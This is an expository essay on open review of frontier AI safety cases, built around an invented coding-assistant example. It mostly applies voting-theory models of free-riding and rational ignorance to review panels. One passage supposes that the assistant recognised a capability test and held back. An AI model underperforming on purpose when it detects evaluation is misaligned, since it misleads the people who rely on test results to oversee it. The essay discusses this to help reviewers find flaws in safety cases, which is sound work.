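# Informed participation in open review of frontier AI safety cases

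## Safety cases and the people who review them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to aerospace, cars and healthcare. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and companies have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Someone else reviews it, and then a decision-maker decides what to do.

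Reviewers should find any mistakes in a safety case's argument, but doing so takes a lot of work. In a large open group, each reviewer may leave that work to the others. No study appears to have measured how often this happens with safety cases, so most of what can be said about it comes from voting theory, laboratory experiments and other kinds of review.

### What a safety case contains

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. In their sketch, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims which, if true, together imply that the developer has met the objectives. Evidence supports the claims at the bottom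 of the hierarchy, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer persuades the reviewer otherwise. A list of good practices is not enough, because the developer must explain why following them makes the outcome acceptable.

In an invented example, a company wants to sell a coding assistant to the public. Its top claim is that the assistant will not give an amateur meaningful help in breaking into a water utility's control system. The company makes an inability argument, that the assistant could not carry out such a break-in even if it tried. As evidence, the company reports that the assistant attempted 40 simulated break-ins and completed none. The scope is this version of the model, sold through the company's own service, for one year.

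The argument from "none of 40" to the top claim assumes, without stating it, that the simulated utilities resemble real ones, that the assistant was trying, and that a customer could not get more out of it than the company's testers did. Each assumption is open to a defeater, which is a specific doubt or counter-argument that undermines a claim in the case if left unanswered. For example, the assistant may have recognised the test and held back, or all 40 simulations may have used the same old model of pump controller. A good case answers the defeaters its writers thought of, and much of a reviewer's value is in finding the ones they missed.

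An informed review is a judgement based on work that could have changed the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who approves a safety case because the company's summary sounds careful has not done one. Rerunning ten of the 40 break-ins with better software tools around the assistant would count, as would checking the list of pump controllers against what utilities actually use.

Some criticism of safety cases bears directly on review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also acknowledge that sceptics say safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. Feakins and colleagues object to the way AI researchers have borrowed the method. In older industries, engineers develop the case from the first design until the system is retired. For frontier AI, developers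 have mostly written it after training to justify a release, which risks what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. A reviewer of such a case sees the developer's final argument but little of the engineering that came before it.

### Appointed and open review

In appointed review, a few named people or organisations do the reviewing, often with private access. Anthropic has the most developed version. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluator. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is on the top tier so far. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and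 roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Open review is review that anyone, or any member of a large self-selected group, may join. It comes in three main forms.

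On an evaluator panel, each member studies the case and gives a grade or a verdict, and an organiser combines the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses such a panel, although its members are appointed and grade companies instead of safety cases. Seven named experts read a file of evidence on nine developers and grade each developer in six areas. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. An open panel would combine verdicts in much the same way but take them from whoever signed up.

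In public comment, people submit written remarks, and no one is required to tally them. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI invited feedback from the community when it issued guidelines for safety cases in September 2026. OpenAI asked for comments on the guidelines and did not give commenters a finished safety case to review.

Volunteer red-teamers attack the system itself and need not read the safety case. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the terms of an OpenAI bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI chose the participants by invitation and application, so the programme was only partly open. In the water-utility example, a panel member would judge whether 40 failed break-ins support the claim, and a commenter might write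 in about the pump controllers. A red-teamer would work with the assistant and try to break in.

### Who publishes, who reviews and who decides

As of early December 2026, outsiders have few complete arguments to read, and Anthropic comes closest to providing them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes partly redacted Risk Reports that assess overall risk based on a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards in place. The reports are due every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic says it aims to have credible, independent outsiders review them, and METR had already reviewed several before it gained its present access. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's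 list of changes to the policy.

When METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had redacted a lot and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the material was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. These reasons have merit, but the redactions limit open review because appointed reviewers have evidence that volunteers will never see.

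OpenAI uses the term "safety case" more directly but discloses less. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the framework for them was still being developed. By 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes OpenAI had introduced, and the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI does not appear to publish the cases. It publishes system cards, which are long accounts of tests and safeguards, such as the recent *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Several outside groups contributed evaluations of that model, including the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, as thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The safety-case documentation goes to at least one appointed assessor, the research organisation Transluce, according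 to an OpenAI announcement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Practice elsewhere is uneven. In evidence collected up to June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had published risk assessments for their leading models, while xAI had published test results without assigning a level of risk. The institute found little or nothing on dangerous capabilities for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Many developers also publish a safety framework, which is a plan for handling risk across all their models, but this is a poor substitute for a case about a particular system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The best scored 34% and the worst 8%, and the commitments were often too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

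Almost everywhere, the developer makes the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. For training runs, the September guidelines add approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and a step for dissents, according to thezvi's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group. It also says it is unclear who inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic writes that third parties with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best judges of safety arguments. No third party has that authority over Anthropic's releases, and its policy remains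 voluntary.

Reviewers normally advise rather than vote. In voting theory, a voter is pivotal when their vote changes the outcome, which happens only if the other votes are evenly split. An adviser is pivotal when they change the decision-maker's mind. This can be easier than swinging a vote, since one reviewer with a working break-in may outweigh fifty approvals, but it can also be harder, since a chief executive may overrule a unanimous panel. According to thezvi, OpenAI dropped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in autumn 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Those researchers could speak directly to the people deciding, which a volunteer usually cannot do.

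### Review as a public good

A sound decision about the coding assistant benefits everyone who drinks the utility's water, whether or not they reviewed anything, and one person's safety does not reduce another's. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Public goods can lead to free-riding, which means leaving a shared task to others because one benefits either way. For example, a reviewer with a job and a family may reasonably assume that someone else among the 200 volunteers will check the pump controllers.

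The temptation is serious because the knowledge in question is costly information, which a reviewer can get only by spending time, money or effort. Reading the summary takes an hour, whereas rerunning ten break-ins might take a week and require paying for computing. A reviewer can weigh that time and money against the value of a better decision, but must first multiply that value by the pivot probability, the chance that their one judgement changes what the group decides or, for advisers, what the decision-maker does. If a week's checking has a one-in-a-hundred chance of changing the decision, it brings the reviewer on average a hundredth of what a corrected decision is worth to them. This calculation leaves out other motives some people have, such as enjoying the work or wanting credit for it.

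Each reviewer's best choice depends on what the others do. Their choices are in equilibrium when nobody would gain by changing only their own. Suppose that none of the 200 volunteers reruns any tests, and that each values their free evenings more than the slight improvement they could expect to make to the decision by rerunning tests on their own. This pattern is then an equilibrium and will tend to persist, even if all 200 would prefer that everyone did a share.

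### Majorities when information is free

The case for asking many people rests largely on the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members' errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

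The arithmetic for a small panel is short. Suppose that three reviewers of the water-utility case each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether the top claim holds, and that the decision-maker follows the majority. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, the 3 being there because any of the three could be the one who errs. Together that makes 0.784, or about 78%. For any odd number n of reviewers, the general formula adds up the chances of every possible correct majority:

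P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of n. At p = 0.7 it gives about 87% for seven reviewers and 94% for thirteen. Thirteen people, none of whom anyone would trust alone with the decision, are together wrong about one time in sixteen.

Both conditions matter. If all thirteen reviewers take their view from the same misleading summary, their errors coincide and the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer. If reviewers do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. At 40% individual accuracy, a majority of thirteen is right only about 23% of the time. A developer's well-written but mistaken argument could plausibly produce either failure, since every reviewer starts from the same document.

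The theorem also assumes that each reviewer is already right 70% of the time. Adding reviewers makes the majority more reliable, but it also makes each reviewer's vote less likely to decide the outcome. With three reviewers at 70%, the other two split 42% of the time, leaving the third to decide. With thirteen, the other twelve split evenly about 8% of the time. If a reviewer who does no work can only guess, and reaching 70% takes the week of rerun tests, the majority's accuracy depends on how many of the thirteen still do the tests.

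## The view that large panels stay uninformed

Economists have an old argument about elections, juries and committees. Applied to the coding assistant, it implies that most of the thirteen reviewers would skip the tests and the organiser would mostly be counting guesses.

### Rational ignorance and group size

In *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs started from the rule that people making any decision should get more information only if they expect its benefit to outweigh the resources needed to get it. In a large electorate, one vote is so unlikely to settle the result that the benefit of becoming informed is close to zero, even if the wrong party would govern very badly. Downs concluded that it is irrational for most citizens to study politics in order to vote well. Staying uninformed for this reason is usually called rational ignorance.

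People pick up some information without looking for it, through conversation or the car radio, and Downs left this out of his calculation. A safety-case reviewer similarly picks up the company's summary and the press coverage with almost no effort. Neither is likely to include the fact that all 40 simulated break-ins used the same pump controller, an old model.

Downs also thought a rational person might still study if they enjoy it, expect a very close vote, want to sway other voters, or want to lobby the government. The last two reasons fit some reviewers well. A commenter who persuades a developer's safety staff that the simulations are unrealistic is lobbying, and needs to know the subject. These reasons fit less well for somebody who submits one verdict among several hundred. Downs did not think a government could order its citizens to be well informed, because it is hard to measure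 how informed people are and nobody agrees how informed each citizen should be. The organiser of an open panel has much the same difficulty, because they see 200 verdicts but not the work behind them.

Mancur Olson, another economist, extended the reasoning in 1965 to any group that wants a shared benefit. A member will pay for the benefit alone only if their own share of it exceeds the whole cost. In a larger group the typical share is smaller, so any one member, or any handful of members, is less likely to gain enough to pay. Larger groups also cost more to organise. Olson expected them to provide little or none of the benefit unless somebody rewarded or punished members individually, as the organiser of a paid committee can. Small groups are more likely to provide it, especially if one member cares enough to bear the entire cost. Olson also argued that each person in a crowded meeting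 prepares less than they would if they were deciding alone, because they know that careful preparation will hardly affect the decision.

Part of Olson's argument applies poorly to safety cases. A safe water supply is worth as much to a reviewer on a panel of 1,000 as to one on a panel of three, so a reviewer's benefit from a sound decision does not shrink as the panel grows. Larger panels do reduce each reviewer's influence, which is the basis of later models of juries and committees.

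### When checking is worth its cost

*Voting with endogenous information acquisition* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2017) sets out a simple version of the model, restated here for the water-utility case. An odd number N of reviewers must decide whether the company's top claim is true. The claim is initially equally likely to be true or false. Each reviewer may pay a fixed cost c to study the case, and one who does judges the claim correctly with probability x, which is above one half. A reviewer who does not study can only guess. Everyone must vote, the majority decides, and each reviewer receives a value M if the decision is right and nothing if it is wrong.

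Let p be the pivot probability, here the chance that the others split evenly. When they do, a guess produces the right decision half the time and a studied vote produces it with probability x. Studying therefore raises the chance of a right decision by (x − 1/2)p, and this is worth (x − 1/2)pM to the reviewer. Studying pays if that amount is at least c. Dividing both sides by M gives the condition:

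(x − 1/2)p ≥ c/M

The pivot probability depends on what the other reviewers do. If each of them studies with probability σ, then each votes correctly with probability z = σx + (1 − σ)/2, and

p = C(N − 1, (N − 1)/2) · [z(1 − z)]^((N − 1)/2).

A bigger panel lowers p, and so do better-informed colleagues, because they tend to agree.

Suppose a reviewer who studies is right 70% of the time, studying lowers the reviewer's payoff by 8 points, and a right decision raises it by 100. Then c/M is 0.08 and x − 1/2 is 0.2, so a reviewer should study only if the pivot probability is at least 0.4. On a panel of three, the other two reviewers split with probability 0.5 if they are guessing and 0.42 if both have studied. Both probabilities are above 0.4, so each reviewer studies whatever the others do, and the panel is right 78.4% of the time.

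On a panel of seven, a reviewer's vote decides the outcome only if the other six split evenly. This happens with probability 0.3125 if they are all guessing, and less often if they have all studied, so nobody finds studying worthwhile. All seven guess, and the panel is right 50% of the time. Adding four people to a fairly good panel of three has made it no better than chance, although the case is no harder and the reviewers are no less able. With thirteen reviewers, the probability of casting the deciding vote is at most about 0.23, and the outcome is the same.

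The cost of 8 in this example is close to a threshold, since it is the highest whole-number cost at which all three members of the small panel study. The predictions for other costs and for perfectly accurate study vary a good deal. Each cell in the table gives the chance that a reviewer studies, followed by the chance that the panel is right, assuming all reviewers behave alike.

| Accuracy after studying | Cost, if a right decision is worth 100 | Panel of 3 | Panel of 7 | Panel of 13 |
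|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 100%, 78.4% | 67%, 77.3% | 0%, 50% |
| 70% | 8 | 100%, 78.4% | 0%, 50% | 0%, 50% |
| 70% | 25 | 0%, 50% | 0%, 50% | 0%, 50% |
| 100% | 5 | 89%, 99.2% | 56%, 95.5% | 36%, 91.2% |
| 100% | 8 | 83%, 97.8% | 45%, 90.2% | 24%, 81.0% |

At a cost of 5, seven imperfect reviewers do almost as well as three, because the larger number of reviewers nearly makes up for each one studying less often. When studying settles the question completely, accuracy declines gradually, and a panel of thirteen is still right 81% of the time at the higher cost. The total collapse occurs when study is expensive and still leaves the reviewer unsure, as is unfortunately the case in much safety-case review. These predictions assume that people calculate correctly, but Bhattacharya and colleagues' laboratory participants often studied more than they should have.

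### A panel of 1,001

Open review might attract far more than thirteen people. Suppose one of 1,001 reviewers is deciding whether to study the same case, and none of the others has studied it. The other 1,000 guesses split exactly in half with probability about 0.025. Multiplying this by 0.2 makes studying worth about half a point, but the reviewer would give up 8 points to study.

If studying the case takes a week, the first person on a panel of 1,001 to study it must value a right decision at about 200 weeks of their own time, or nearly four years, for the effort to be worthwhile. The figure is 16 weeks for a panel of seven and ten weeks for a panel of three. It grows with the square root of the panel's size, so quadrupling the number of reviewers roughly doubles it.

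If all the others have studied, about 700 of the 1,000 will vote correctly, and the chance of a 500–500 split is around 3 in 10^40. That chance is too small to justify any realistic amount of effort, so the last reviewer should not study. A huge panel on which everyone studies therefore cannot be an equilibrium, even if every member would like it to be.

If reviewers lost only 0.1 points by studying, instead of 8, each of the 1,001 would study with a probability of about 14% in equilibrium. Roughly 140 people would read the case, nearly 860 would guess, and the majority would be right about 96% of the time. If they lost 0.6 points, nobody would read the case and accuracy would be 50%. So the same condition that predicts ignorance on most large panels predicts excellent results when the loss from studying is small enough. The condition also doesn't specify what M includes. A volunteer who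 counts the safety of every household on the water system may value a right decision very highly, and 200 weeks might not be an absurd figure for that person.

Assuming that idle reviewers guess at random also favors the large panel, since these reviewers may instead all follow the developer's summary. If everyone else approves by default, the votes never split evenly, so one reviewer who studies the case cannot change the outcome. Approval without study is then an equilibrium even on a panel of three, and the panel is right only when the developer is right.

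### Why small panels come out ahead

A reviewer working alone has a pivot probability of 1. Beyond some panel size, an extra colleague can discourage more study than they contribute.

Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, applied this to American juries and showed that a jury of twelve may decide worse than a jury of six, because each juror has less reason to pay attention in court. The result does not depend on idle jurors voting at random, since jurors in the model can follow colleagues who paid attention. Judges had said that juries of six were inferior, and the Condorcet jury theorem seemed to support them.

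Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, reworked the model with attentive jurors who are right 75% of the time, and set the effort of being attentive at one tenth of the value of a right verdict. Under Mukhopadhaya's assumptions, a jury of three was the most accurate. One of those assumptions was that the jurors get nothing if none of them is attentive, as if the verdict were then certain to be wrong. When Bag and colleagues assumed a coin toss instead, accuracy fell with every juror added from one up to twelve. After they subtracted the jurors' effort from the benefits, a single juror was best under either assumption.

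The problem remains even if jurors who pay attention learn the truth for certain. Guha (2016) modelled this case in *Secret ballots and costly information gathering*, with jurors who vote secretly and without discussion. The effort of paying attention is again set at a tenth of the value of a right verdict. On a jury of three, each juror pays attention with a probability of about 77%, and the jury is right 96% of the time. These figures fall to 37% and 85% on a jury of seven, and to 8% and 62% on a jury of fifteen. The average juror is also worse off on the larger juries, despite making less effort.

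Three is not necessarily the right number everywhere. *Information Acquisition in Committees* indicates that the best size does not consistently rise or fall as members' information becomes more accurate. Guha also found a situation that favours larger juries. If inattentive jurors are more likely to be wrong than right, as they might be after reading a slick but mistaken summary, the jury can settle into either a high-attention or a low-attention equilibrium. Smaller juries do better in the high-attention equilibrium. In the low-attention equilibrium, which Guha associates with groups that tolerate slacking, adding jurors helps up to a limit.

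Small panels also face pressure from the people whose work they review. *A Capture Theory of Committees* describes a committee in which only one member becomes informed, because the others free-ride. Appointing the uninformed members still makes sense because an interested party must then influence more people to get its way. For safety cases, this is a reason to be wary of a panel of two or three reviewers who depend on the developer for access or income.

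### Voting rules that need a large majority

An organiser worried about careless approval might require more than a simple majority, perhaps even unanimity, before a model can be released. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) examines such rules when members must acquire their own information at a cost. It finds that requiring a large majority to change the status quo can be the best rule only if the information available to each member is accurate enough, whatever the voters' preferences and the cost of the information. An earlier version, *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals* (Persico, 2000), reports that this result also holds when members differ from one another.

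The intuition in Koriyama and Szentes's (2009) *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* is that a member is rarely pivotal under unanimity unless the others' information is good. Suppose that seven reviewers have all studied a case, that it is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that the company may release the model only if all seven approve. One reviewer's vote matters only if the other six approve. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, a reviewer's vote matters about 6% of the time, compared with 19% under simple majority rule. If each is right 95% of the time, it matters about 37% of the time, compared with 0.2% under simple majority rule.

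A reviewer under the unanimity rule can also expect somebody else to block a bad case. If the case is unsound and the other six reviewers have each studied it enough to judge it correctly 70% of the time, at least one of them will reject it more than 99.9% of the time. This holds only if the six have studied the case, and each of them has the same reason not to. Persico's condition does not depend on preferences, so a strong dislike of wrongful release is not enough to justify unanimity. The reviewers must also be able to judge reliably, and an organiser who uses an open call has little assurance that they can.

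### Fixed costs and identical reviewers

In the models so far, a reviewer either puts in the full effort of becoming informed or learns nothing. If people can instead learn a very small amount with very little effort, a large group may do much better. The rival view, that many slightly informed reviewers can be right together, is based on this possibility. Koriyama and Szentes defend the all-or-nothing assumption as more realistic in many settings. A juror has to sit through the trial even if they ignore it, and a company pays its consultant even if it throws the report away.

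Their point seems right for at least part of safety-case review. Before rerunning a break-in, a reviewer has to understand what the company claims, get access to the assistant and build the simulated utility, and none of that work changes the reviewer's mind. Checking a list of pump controllers against an industry catalogue takes much less preparation, so the assumption fits some defeaters better than others.

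These models also treat reviewers as identical, but volunteers differ in what they already know. An engineer who has spent years maintaining pump controllers may immediately see the weakness in the simulations. Martinelli's *Rational Ignorance and Voting Behavior* allows the cost of information to differ between voters. The fraction of voters who inform themselves still falls to zero as the electorate grows. But if some voters' costs can be arbitrarily close to zero, there is an equilibrium in which some people stay informed however large the electorate becomes, and it is better than any equilibrium in which nobody does. Koriyama and Szentes give the other half of Martinelli's result, which is that if every voter's cost is above some minimum, nobody in a sufficiently large electorate acquires information. How well informed an open panel is therefore depends a great deal on whether it attracts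 a few people who already know most of what they need.

Differences in skill can also do harm. Majority voting gives a knowledgeable engineer's vote the same weight as that of someone who has read only the summary. Triossi (2009), in *Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin?*, found that majority voting can fail to combine what people know when voters have unequal skills, and that improving their skills corrects only part of the failure.

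### What non-readers do with their votes

The fall to 50% accuracy depends heavily on forcing everyone to vote. Suppose the same panel of seven, with 70% accuracy and a cost of 8, lets reviewers who have not studied abstain, and a coin decides if nobody votes or the votes are tied. If only one reviewer studies and the rest abstain, that reviewer decides the outcome and raises its accuracy from 50% to 70%. This 20-point gain exceeds the cost of 8, so everyone staying uninformed is no longer an equilibrium.

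Uninformed jurors do abstain in the model of Bag and colleagues. With these numbers, its formulas give each of the seven reviewers about an 18% chance of studying, and the panel is right about 66% of the time. As the panel grows, even to thousands of members, the average number who study settles at about 1.2 and accuracy at about 65%. This is worse than a panel of three on which everyone studies, but much better than a coin toss.

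Those figures still assume symmetric behaviour, meaning that every reviewer is equally likely to study. The main reply from Bag and colleagues is that reviewers might divide the work unevenly. If three of the seven study and the other four abstain, the panel is right 78.4% of the time. If one of the three stopped studying, accuracy would fall to 70%, and that reviewer would lose 8.4 points on average to save 8 points of effort. If a fourth reviewer studied, their vote could at most create a tie, so the extra work would add nothing. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium, and it remains one if the panel has 1,001 reviewers and 998 abstain.

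In such asymmetric equilibria, accuracy rises to a maximum at some panel size and then levels off instead of falling, because the extra members do nothing. Bag and colleagues also found that jurors would not unanimously prefer the symmetric equilibrium. A unanimous preference would have been a reason to dismiss the others. Jurors who never pay attention want only the most accurate verdict, whereas jurors who share the work prefer to share it with more people, even though the verdict becomes less accurate.

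Attention can be split unevenly even when jurors cannot abstain. Guha's model, in which votes are compulsory and secret and attentive jurors know the right answer, has an equilibrium where a bare majority pays attention and the jury is always right. When the effort of paying attention is set at one tenth, this equilibrium exists only for juries of three or five. On larger juries, an attentive juror has reason to stop paying attention and rely on the chance that at least one inattentive juror guesses correctly.

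These equilibria are a serious answer to the claim that more reviewers must mean worse decisions. They are less useful for an open call, because the reviewers have to know which three of them are reading. The organiser of an appointed panel can name the three, but among 1,001 strangers, each may believe that three others are already reading, and the theory gives them no way to find out who is wrong. Bhattacharya and colleagues reshuffled their groups every round partly to give participants little opportunity to settle into such roles.

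Letting people abstain has a similar practical weakness, since they may vote anyway. The theory in *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?* predicts that compulsory voting leads people to study more when information is easy to get, and that allowing abstention does so when getting it takes moderate effort. In the accompanying experiments, uninformed people voted even when they were free not to. Each such vote makes an informed vote less likely to be decisive.

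### How much an oversized panel loses

Koriyama and Szentes offer the most hopeful reply. In their model, committee members choose whether to spend resources on gathering information. They then pool what they learned, so members who learned nothing add no noise and the committee makes the best decision its combined evidence allows. The remaining question is how much society loses if an organiser makes the committee too large.

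A member will gather information if its expected contribution, given what the others have gathered, is greater than its cost. Each additional piece contributes less, so all members gather information only up to a certain committee size. Adding members up to that size always helps, but the committee still gathers less information than would be best for society because each member ignores the benefit to everyone else. Beyond that size, some members stay idle or choose at random whether to gather information, and there can be several equilibria of differing quality. The best committee size is either that threshold or one member more.

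Making a committee larger than the best size does surprisingly little harm. Even the worst equilibrium in any larger committee is better for society than a committee two members smaller than the best one. In an example from Koriyama and Szentes, society has 100 people, information is very easy to acquire, and the best committee has twelve members. Putting all 100 people on the committee would still be better than choosing ten. They conclude that an organiser who is unsure how good the members' information will be may do well to make the committee as large as possible.

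This is hard to reconcile with the panel of seven that falls to 50%, but the difference is mostly due to how the two studies pool information. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' study, idle voters cancel out informed ones, while in Koriyama and Szentes's, idle members say nothing and others present evidence. An open review in which people post their test results and the decision-maker reads them is closer to Koriyama and Szentes's arrangement. A panel that counts approvals from whoever signed up is closer to Bhattacharya and colleagues'.

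The theorem also requires the value of additional information to fall off quickly, in the sense that each piece's contribution is a rising fraction of the one before. Koriyama and Szentes show that this condition holds for some kinds of graded evidence, where one member may be nearly certain and another only mildly inclined. The condition fails when every member receives a "yes" or "no" of equal strength, because the second, fourth and sixth verdicts can at most produce a tie and so add nothing. In that case, even if information is free, there is an equilibrium in which only one member gets it. The result therefore doesn't cover reviewers who report only "approve" or "reject", but it may cover reviewers who explain what they found and how sure they are.

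The guarantee also weakens as information takes more effort to acquire. A committee of 100 is useful if it does better than a committee of ten. But if a safety case takes so much effort to check that the best committee has only two members, the theorem guarantees only that a large panel will do better than no reviewers at all.

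## The view that many slightly informed reviewers can be right together

In the models that end at 50% accuracy, a reviewer either does a whole week of work or learns nothing. *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli 2003, journal version 2006) lets people choose how much to learn. Each person still learns less as the group grows, as Downs expected, but the group can be right most of the time, or even nearly always. How often it is right depends on how much effort it takes to learn a very small amount.

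### Choosing how much to learn

The N reviewers vote as in the all-or-nothing model, but each now chooses a number x between 0 and 1/2 and judges the claim correctly with probability 1/2 + x. (Earlier, x was the whole probability.) Learning has a cost C(x), which is zero at x = 0 and rises more and more steeply as x increases. Every reviewer gains r if the group decides correctly.

A reviewer keeps learning until the expected gain from slightly more accuracy equals its cost:

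p · r = C′(x)

Here p is the pivot probability and C′(x) is the marginal cost, the rate at which the cost rises with x. As the panel grows, p shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Suppose C′(0), the marginal cost of the first bit of accuracy, is above zero. Then on a large enough panel, p · r is below C′(0) even if everyone else is guessing, so nobody learns anything and the majority is right half the time. If C′(0) is zero, everyone learns something, however large the panel.

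Whether reviewers learn enough depends on C″(0), which measures how quickly the marginal cost of information rises from zero. Martinelli proved that if C″(0) is positive and finite, the majority's accuracy approaches a value between 50% and 100% as the panel grows. If C″(0) is zero, accuracy approaches 100%. If C″(0) is infinite, accuracy approaches 50%.

### Why the size of the panel can drop out

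In the proof, learning raises the average number of right votes to Nx above half the panel. Chance typically moves the count up or down by about √N/2, its standard deviation. Let k be the ratio of Nx to √N/2, which is 2x√N. On a large panel, the majority is right with probability Φ(k), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k. If x shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the panel grows, k and the panel's accuracy stay constant. If x shrinks more slowly, the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

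Take the cost C(x) = x² and let r = 1. On a large panel, the pivot probability is about 2φ(k)/√N, where φ(k) is the height of the bell curve at k. The marginal cost is 2x, which equals k/√N. Setting the two equal gives

2φ(k)/√N = k/√N, and therefore k = 2φ(k).

The panel's size cancels out of the equation, and the solution is k ≈ 0.647. Since Φ(0.647) ≈ 0.741, the majority is right about 74.1% of the time, whether the panel has a thousand members or a million.

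For the more general cost C(x) = x^γ, with γ above 1, the same steps give

γ(k/2)^(γ − 1) = 2φ(k) · N^((γ − 2)/2).

When γ is above 2, the last factor grows with N, so k must grow too and accuracy approaches 100%. When γ is below 2, that factor and k both shrink towards zero, and accuracy approaches 50%. Martinelli worked through the case γ = 3. With 101 voters, each is right 58.2% of the time and the majority is right 95.3% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figures are 53.2% and 98.0%.

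For comparison with the all-or-nothing model, assume again that a reviewer needs a 40-hour week to reach 70% accuracy. That effort counts as a loss of 8 points, where a right decision is worth 100. Many curves relating effort to accuracy fit this assumption. The table applies Martinelli's condition to four of them and shows how often the panel is right.

| Cost in points | One reviewer | Panel of 13 | Panel of 101 | Panel of 1,001 | Limit |
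|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40x | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 89x^1.5 | 100% | 58% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| 200x² | 75% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 1,000x³ | 68% | 72% | 81% | 89% | 100% |

All four curves meet at 70%, so those that require fewer points below that level require more above it. Reaching certainty takes 20 points on the first curve and 125 on the last. A lone reviewer therefore does best on the curve where a large panel does worst.

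If time is proportional to cost, each of the 1,001 reviewers on the last curve spends a little over two minutes on the case and is right 52% of the time. Together they spend about 38 hours and are right 89% of the time. One person working alone would need 40 hours to be right 70% of the time.

Reviewers still free-ride. On the 200x² curve, each of the 1,001 reviewers also spends about two minutes, and the panel is right 65% of the time. They would all be better off if everyone spent about 2.4 hours, because the panel would then be right 99.9% of the time. But no reviewer gains enough from their own extra hours to put them in.

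The result also relies on people responding sensibly to small probabilities. On these two curves, a reviewer on the panel of 1,001 has a 1% or 2% chance of deciding the outcome. Martinelli points out that if voters ignored such chances completely, the group's decisions would be much worse. Voters might equally overestimate their influence and learn more than the theory predicts.

### When some reviewers learn cheaply

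Reviewers might differ mainly in how hard they find the work. Martinelli's *Rational Ignorance and Voting Behavior* models people who either study fully or not at all, and who differ in how much effort studying takes them. In that model, a small minority is well informed and everyone else knows nothing. When people can instead choose how much to learn, everyone knows almost nothing.

Suppose that studying the case makes any reviewer 70% accurate, and that the effort it takes is spread evenly across reviewers between 0 and 16 points, with the same average of 8. On a panel of 1,001, about 29 people study, each of whom can do it for less than about half a point of effort, or roughly two and a half hours. The panel is right 65% of the time, much better than the 50% it would reach if studying took everyone 8 points. Quadrupling the panel doubles the number who study, but it also doubles the typical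 effect of luck among the guessers, so accuracy stays at 65%.

The 972 guesses account for most of the majority's errors here. If the same 29 people studied and everyone else stayed silent, the majority would be right about 99% of the time.

### The swing voter's curse

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) showed that people who know they are uninformed may prefer to stay silent even when voting takes no effort. Its main example also applies to the coding assistant. Suppose all the reviewers initially think the top claim is 90% likely to be true. At least one of them has since found out for certain whether it is, but nobody knows how many have.

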